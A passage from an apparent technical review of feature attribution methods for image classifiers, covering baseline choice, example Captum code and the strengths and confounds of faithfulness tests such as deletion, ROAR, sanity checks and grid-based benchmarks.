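3. At each waypoint, change the image so that the prediction moves towards the next one. The direction takes account of how sensitive the prediction is to each change in the pixels, and a smoothness term discourages speckled changes.
4. Limit the size of the step, both in the prediction and in the pixels.
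5. Integrate the gradient of the class logit along the resulting path, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the endpoint to the input.

With two classes and a prediction of 99% to 1%, the arc covers about 39 degrees, and its midpoint is a prediction of 82% to 18%. The plain average of the start and end predictions is 74.5% to 25.5%. If each step may change the prediction by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of at most 0.01, the method uses 10 steps.

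The user no longer has to decide what a missing pixel looks like, but can't choose the image at the end of the path. Many images could leave the model undecided, and one of them might still look like the original object. As with the altered microscope photograph, an image can produce the right output and still have unsuitable content, so users should look at the endpoint before interpreting the scores.

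The search may also stop before the prediction is uniform. Completeness holds only relative to the endpoint the method reaches, and only up to numerical error. Smaller pixel steps usually reduce this error but leave the prediction further from uniform. FRInGe keeps sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but like the guided path, it violates linearity because the path depends on the model.

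Step 3 requires solving a system of equations at every waypoint, which takes many extra passes through the network. A simpler version, FRInGe-B, avoids most of this computation by using only the probability of the chosen class versus all other classes combined.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared their methods with ten others on six ImageNet networks. The table gives two results per network, and higher is better in every column. The insertion test depends only on the order of the scores. *Magnitude Aligned Scoring* also measures whether the size of the scores matches the changes in the model's confidence.

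| Method | ResNet-18, insertion | ResNet-18, magnitude aligned | Inception-v3, insertion | Inception-v3, magnitude aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.415 | 0.443 | 0.647 | 0.673 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.758 | 0.735 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.709 | 0.761 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.723 | 0.743 |

FRInGe had the best magnitude-aligned insertion score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks, although its uncertainty range overlaps with the blur path's on ResNet-18. The blur path did best on plain insertion and deletion, which Martino and Tschiatschek say may be because those tests also blur the image. On present evidence, FRInGe is worth its extra computation mainly for someone who needs the sizes of the attribution scores and not just their order.

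### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to write down the comparison, for example "Why is the logit for 'cat' higher for this photograph than for a black image?" The baseline follows from it:

| Compare the input with | Baseline |
|---|---|
| An image that shows nothing | Black or another constant colour |
| The same picture without fine detail | Blurred copy |
| Typical data | Training samples |
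| Healthy tissue, or another known class | Samples from that class |
| The most similar image of one other class | Generated counterfactual |
| An input about which the model is undecided | Endpoint of FRInGe |

If a black baseline would hide part of the object, as with the killer whale, a constant colour that doesn't occur in the object avoids the problem without extra computation. A straight path is a sensible default because it is the most thoroughly studied and Captum supports it directly. A different path is worth trying if the maps are too noisy to read, but the comparison above suggests changing the baseline first.

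The second step is to run at least one more baseline. This adds a blurred one to the earlier code:

```python
blurred = normalize(
    T.functional.gaussian_blur(photo, 121, 20.0)).unsqueeze(0)
ig_blurred = ig.attribute(x, baselines=blurred, target=target,
                          n_steps=200, internal_batch_size=20)

black_map = ig_black.sum(dim=1)[0]
blurred_map = ig_blurred.sum(dim=1)[0]
same_sign = (black_map * blurred_map > 0).float().mean()
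```

If the maps from the black and blurred baselines both show high attribution on the cat's face, that finding doesn't depend on which of the two was chosen. If only one does, the user should show both maps and state which baseline each uses, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two maps explain the same output and use the same kind of features before concluding that they really disagree. They then recommend checking the baselines, followed by the numerical error of each map, measured against a run with more steps or samples.

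They also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It is their own suggestion and not an agreed standard. Applied to the cat photograph, it might look like this:

| Item | What to report for the cat photograph |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-18 with its ImageNet weights; logit of the predicted class |
| Features and display | Pixels, summed over colour channels; signed scores; colour limits |
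| Baseline | Black before normalization; also a blurred copy with $\sigma = 20$ |
| Meaning of absence | The pixel has its baseline value |
| Path | Straight line, 200 Gauss-Legendre points |
| Axioms | Completeness, linearity and the others that Integrated Gradients satisfies |
| Approximation | Error of the sum; change in the scores with more points; random seeds, if any |
| Sanity check | Whether the map changes when the network's weights are random |
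| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known failures | Black pixels get no credit from the black baseline |

In their own Integrated Gradients example, they report a numerical error below 1%, measured by comparing a 200-step run with a 2,000-step run. This comparison is a stricter test than checking completeness.

The words "before normalization" in the baseline row are easy to leave out. Kim and colleagues describe their zero baseline as a black image, but their printed code creates the zeros without showing where normalization takes place. If someone repeated the experiment with inputs that were already normalized, the zeros would represent the mean colour, a grey, instead of black. In Kim and colleagues' table, the straight path's score rose from 0.156 to 0.272 when the baseline changed from zero to the mean colour.

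## Which method is most faithful when tested?

Integrated Gradients does better than other methods in some tests of faithfulness and worse than a random ranking of pixels in others. The results for Grad-CAM are just as mixed, and few tests have included occlusion. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in what they count as a correct attribution.

### Why there is no ground truth

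Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained network, so a heat map can't be checked against them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) describe this as a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Judging an explanation requires knowing how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they don't know that.

Even if we knew everything about a model, we could not determine which method is most faithful. We can work out every output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ by hand, yet Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value gave its inputs different scores in the earlier example. Each pair of scores is correct under that method's definition of a contribution, and we cannot find out which definition is right by measuring the model.

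Asking people whether a heat map looks right doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A map that highlighted the dog would look convincing but would misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

Researchers test whether a map has properties that a faithful map should have, but each test adds its own assumption. For example, when Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, they had to assume that occlusion was faithful.

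### Deletion and insertion

If a map is faithful, removing the pixels with the highest scores should lower the output quickly. The deletion test replaces pixels one after another in order of their scores, highest first, and adds up the outputs along the way:

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} F(x \text{ with its top } i \text{ pixels replaced})$$

A lower total is better. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a higher total is better.

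Both tests need something to put in place of a pixel, so they have a baseline too. Picard and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by running the deletion test on over 15 attribution methods with 11 replacement schemes, using a ResNet-50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet images. The schemes included zeros, the average colour of the dataset or of the image, random noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal between schemes, so a researcher could pick a scheme that favours a particular method.

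A linear model shows why. Take

$$F(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$$

at the input $(0.3, 0.7, 0.9)$, where the output is $1.2 + 2.1 + 0.9 = 4.2$. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give scores of 1.2, 2.1 and 0.9, so the test deletes $x_2$ first, then $x_1$, then $x_3$. If the replacement value is zero, the outputs are 2.1, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 3.0. The gradient is $(4, 3, 1)$, so with the gradient as the attribution the test deletes $x_1$ first. The outputs are then 3.0, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 3.9.

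Picard and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general. When the replacement value is zero, deleting feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best order is from the largest $w_i x_i$ to the smallest. Integrated Gradients, occlusion, gradient times input and RISE all produce that order.

They then switch to uniform noise between 0 and 1 and conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal. This part of the proof has a mistake. The formula adds the noise to the pixel, which raises the pixel by ½ and the output by $w_i/2$ on average. Starting with the smallest weight therefore keeps the total low, but this is the reverse of the gradient's order. The best order does, however, now depend only on the weights and not on the input.

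In their experiments, noise replaces the pixel, which gives a third result. The output then falls by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac12)$ on average, which is the score from Integrated Gradients or occlusion with a mid-grey baseline. The table lists the average deletion totals for the example.

| Order of deletion | Zero | Noise in the pixel's place | Noise added to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, baseline 0 | **3.0** | 12.0 | 21.6 |
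| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, baseline ½ | 3.3 | **10.8** | 20.1 |
| Gradient | 3.9 | 13.4 | 22.1 |
| Gradient, reversed | 4.5 | 11.0 | **19.1** |

So the main point survives the mistake. The model and the input are the same in all three columns, and a different order wins each time. With zeros or with noise in the pixel's place, the winner is the method whose baseline matches the replacement value. (The Distill comparison of baselines ran into the same difficulty.)

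Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues also measured how unusual each altered image was for the network, using its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. The test starts with an image made up only of replacement values, and they think maps score well mostly by returning the network to familiar inputs in a few steps. If so, the rankings are stable because the test consistently measures something other than faithfulness. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, comes from the early steps, when the image is still fairly normal.

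On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was less stable too. Kim and colleagues compared integration paths by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues tried the same subtraction with 12 methods and 10 replacement schemes, and the ranking still depended on the scheme.

### A replacement image made for the network

According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement should remove information and keep the image in-distribution, but none of the 11 schemes did both. The schemes that removed the most information also produced the strangest images, and the ResNet confidently assigned classes to several images that contained only replacement values.

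They also reject generative infilling for this purpose. In the husky example, an infilling network would replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence would remain. In another of their examples, a map highlighting random pixels and one highlighting a coherent region led to almost the same reconstructed picture, so both maps would get the same deletion score.

Their alternative is an image that brings every activation in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. They give the image the typical frequencies of a photograph, then adjust how those frequencies line up to reduce the activations. If the activations reach zero, only the last layer's biases affect the logits. Relative to how unusual it made the pictures, this image removed more information than the other schemes did.

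The remedy has limits. The search may not find the best image, each network needs its own image, and pasting parts of any fixed image into a photograph still breaks up the photograph. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. On a ResNet, the second-to-last layer contains the averages of the last feature maps, so zero activations there mean blank feature maps. These are also Grad-CAM's implicit baseline at that layer, so the test might favour Grad-CAM, just as zeros favour Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

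### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train the network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain". It replaces the highest-scored pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the pixels were important, accuracy should fall sharply.

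Hooker and colleagues showed that retraining makes a large difference. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike its training images, rather than from the loss of information.

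Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the retrained network's accuracy less than removing random pixels did, on all three datasets and at every fraction of pixels removed from 10% to 90%. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation also did worse than random. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, did at least as well as these three methods.

This may not have been a fair test of Integrated Gradients. The baseline was black, while removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and 25 steps is near the low end of the recommended range. But the gradient uses neither a baseline nor steps and did about as badly, so these choices can't be the main explanation for its poor result.

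A more basic objection is that ROAR tests an explanation of one network by training another. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful map gives that feature all the credit. When that feature is removed, the new network can learn from the other one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

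They didn't test occlusion or Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10 and included Grad-CAM, which was among the best methods. Integrated Gradients again did poorly. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps, and Grad-CAM's maps are always blurry because they come from a small grid. Removing the pixels that a blurry map ranks highest takes out whole regions, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels that a new network can often use to guess the missing ones. This could give Grad-CAM an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

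### What happened to the negative scores

Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR on three small datasets with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and again found that all three were worse than random. They attribute this to ROAR removing the pixels with the highest scores first, which leaves those with the most negative scores until last. Those pixels often lie on the object and help the new network recognize it.

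Softmax can easily cause parts of the object to have negative scores. Suppose whiskers add 1 to the logit for "tiger cat" and 2 to the logit for "tabby". If these are the only classes, the whiskers lower the probability of "tiger cat" even though they raise its logit, so an attribution of the probability correctly gives them a negative score. Removing the highest-scoring 90% of pixels therefore leaves the whiskers in the picture, and a new network can learn to recognise a tiger cat by them.

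An easy correction is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had in effect already tried this by squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking. With squared scores, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than random on their datasets. The signs therefore seem to explain why the method did worse than random before, but not why it did only slightly better once they were removed.

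Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, which keeps the highest-scored pixels, replaces the rest and measures how much accuracy the network retains. They adjust only the final classification layer instead of retraining the whole network, which makes the test about 100 times faster and leaves most of the explained network unchanged. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, where higher is better.

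| Dataset and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated Gradients performs best on the four convolutional networks but fails on Swin-T, a transformer, where its curves are almost the same as those of a random ranking. Adding noise along the path raised its result to 30.1 on both Swin-T and ResNet-50.

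Cai and colleagues suspect that the path through Swin-T has a long saturated stretch, which would also explain why gradient times input did equally badly (2.1). They also suggest that contributions cancel along the straight line, as in $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, where both features score 0. But nothing cancels in that example, because the gradient is zero at every point on the line. The output is 0 at both ends, so there is no change to attribute.

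The four wins are weaker evidence than they look. The removed pixels take the same value as the baseline of Integrated Gradients, the same match that decided the deletion test on the linear model. Cai and colleagues defend this choice because a score only has a meaning relative to its baseline. That is reasonable for checking whether Integrated Gradients works as claimed, but it favours Integrated Gradients over methods that have no baseline. They also cite its wins as support for their test, because theory had led them to expect those wins. If the test is accepted for that reason, its results can't also support the theory. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, and found that this hardly separated the methods.

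### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a much weaker requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If an attribution method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They replaced the weights layer by layer, from the output down, and compared the maps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced much the same maps, which suggests they largely trace edges in the input.

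The outcome for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the map is plotted with absolute or signed values. If a linear model with random weights receives a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, the map is blank in the background and has random positive and negative values inside the digit. The digit is still visible in a plot of absolute values, but a plot that keeps the signs shows that the pattern inside it is meaningless. Occlusion with a black baseline would give the same result, though the study didn't test it.

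Later work has made the test look less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder and colleagues point out that uninformative noise maps easily do well in it. They also show that it can be unfair to good methods, because randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. Channels with strong activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. Failing badly is a good reason to distrust a method, but among methods that pass, the one whose map changes most need not be the best.

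### Image grids with forbidden regions

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) designed a test called *DiFull*, in which part of the correct answer is known. They put four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid and altered VGG11 and ResNet-18 so that the score for each photograph's class depended only on that photograph. Any attribution to the other three cells is therefore wrong. To make the test harder, they put two different photographs of the same class in opposite corners.

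Integrated Gradients did almost perfectly, which was nearly guaranteed because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Its only errors came from windows that straddled the border between two cells and so assigned some attribution to pixels on the wrong side.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Draelos and Carin described this flaw, which comes from giving each channel a single weight. But the test's own modification helps expose it, because DiFull gives each photograph its own classifier and so makes the gradients vary across a feature map. At the last layer of an unmodified ResNet-18, the gradients are uniform over each map.

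Rao and colleagues also ran an older test, the *Grid Pointing Game*, which leaves the network unaltered and uses four different classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right cell, and an even map scores 0.25. Here the order is reversed. Grad-CAM at the last layer did well, while Integrated Gradients on the pixels was so noisy that positive attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.

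Grad-CAM has the easier task in that comparison, because it explains only the final part of the network. The layer seems to matter more here than the method. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same last layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did poorly at the early layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, found the same trends in other architectures.

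Blurring Integrated Gradients maps also helps. On VGG11, Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel scores with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on images 448 pixels wide. The smoothed maps beat Grad-CAM's last-layer maps in the Grid Pointing Game. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' results from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they more often succeeded and failed on the same images. Pixel noise had apparently hidden information that was already in the maps. Anyone who needs only a rough location can therefore get it by blurring Integrated Gradients, though some of the attribution will leak across borders.

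Neither test shows whether the attribution scores within the right cell are correct. In the Grid Pointing Game, even attribution to another cell may be correct. For example, one grid contained two breeds of dog, and the second dog influenced the network's score for the first dog's breed.

*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, estimates how important each part of an object is to the network. It uses computer-generated birds that can be rendered without a beak, wings or other parts, and compares the network's output with and without a part. This is a great improvement on covering the part with a grey square, because a bird rendered without a beak has no hole in it. However, removing a single part is still a form of occlusion, so it misses redundant evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species.

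### A network that forecasts a known system

In physics, the equations behind the data are sometimes known exactly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection that is famous for its chaotic behaviour:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac83 z$$

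They trained a small network to forecast the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). They then used the system's equations to compute how a small change in each starting value affects each later value, which gave them true derivatives to compare with the network's.

Higgs and colleagues built a reference for each family of methods by putting the true derivatives into that family's formula. They used the derivatives themselves for the plain gradient, and the derivatives multiplied by the starting values for gradient times input. For Integrated Gradients, they integrated the true derivatives along the line from the baseline, the average state.

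Each family agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for one variant of LRP, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Whichever reference was taken as the truth, the matching family would have ranked first. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families answer different questions rather than approximate a single true explanation. The example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ also suggests this.

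The explanations matched the physics worst where the forecasts were most accurate. The Lorenz system circles two lobes and sometimes crosses from one to the other. On the lobes, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong derivatives. Forecasts are less accurate in the unstable region between the lobes, where a network needs nearly correct derivatives to forecast even moderately well.

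A mismatch on the lobes therefore doesn't prove that an attribution method has failed. The references describe the physical system, and if the network has learned something different, a faithful explanation should differ from them. The study is better evidence of when a network has learned the right physics than of which method describes the network best. It didn't include occlusion, and Grad-CAM doesn't apply because the network has no convolutional layers.

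Higgs and colleagues also mention an earlier synthetic benchmark in which the correct answer is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. Each feature's true contribution is therefore easy to define, but the benchmark wouldn't help you choose between Integrated Gradients and occlusion, because they agree on such models if they use the same baseline.

| Test | Winner among the three methods | Main confound |
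|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Changes with the replacement value | The replacement is itself a baseline |
| Insertion | No clear winner, though rankings are steadier | Most of the score comes from out-of-distribution images |
| Remove and retrain | Grad-CAM; occlusion not tested | Favours blurry maps and leaves negative scores in the image |
| Keep and fine-tune | Only Integrated Gradients tested; it beats other gradient methods except on Swin-T | Replacement value matches its baseline |
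| Random weights | Grad-CAM passes; Integrated Gradients keeps the outline of the input | Pure noise passes too |
| Grid with disconnected photographs | Integrated Gradients and occlusion | The altered network is unusually hard on Grad-CAM |
| Grid Pointing Game | Grad-CAM over Integrated Gradients at their usual layers, a tie at the same layer | Other photographs can really affect the score |
| Lorenz-63 | Only Integrated Gradients tested; it best matches its own reference | The references describe the physics, not the network |

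### Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can be useful even if nobody can prove it is the most faithful. For example, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. The baseline set all atom and atom-pair features to zero. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. A chemist would expect the neighbours to matter.

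The researchers then looked at the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs. Any two atoms of the same element with the same numbers of each type of bond contributed identically, wherever they were in the molecule. This was independent evidence of the flaw suggested by the scores. Occlusion would probably have exposed it too, since removing either of two atoms that the network treats identically has the same effect.

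Another suspicious pattern turned up in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The network had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. People can recognise this kind of mistake at once when the word is highlighted, and they can test it by changing the name.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In the main study, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres et al., 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs from a set of 1,796 under three conditions: unaided, with the model's predicted grades, and with the grades plus an Integrated Gradients heat map. They detected 79.4% of cases of moderate or worse disease unaided, 87.5% with the grades, and 88.7% with the grades and heat map.

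Nearly all of the gain in detection therefore came from the grades. Grades and heat maps together made the doctors more accurate than they were unaided for patients who had the disease, but less accurate for patients who didn't, possibly because the doctors mistook bright spots on a healthy retina for lesions. A heat map usually has bright spots even when there is nothing to find, because the software stretches the colours to fit the range of scores.

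Colin and colleagues compared all three methods, among others, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Participants saw a classifier's decisions with heat maps, then had to predict its decisions on new images. The maps helped people notice that a husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background, but none of the methods helped them predict a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. A heat map can reveal that a network relies on snow because it shows which parts of an image affect the decision. It doesn't show how the network uses the features in those parts, which people need to know to predict when it will confuse two similar animals.
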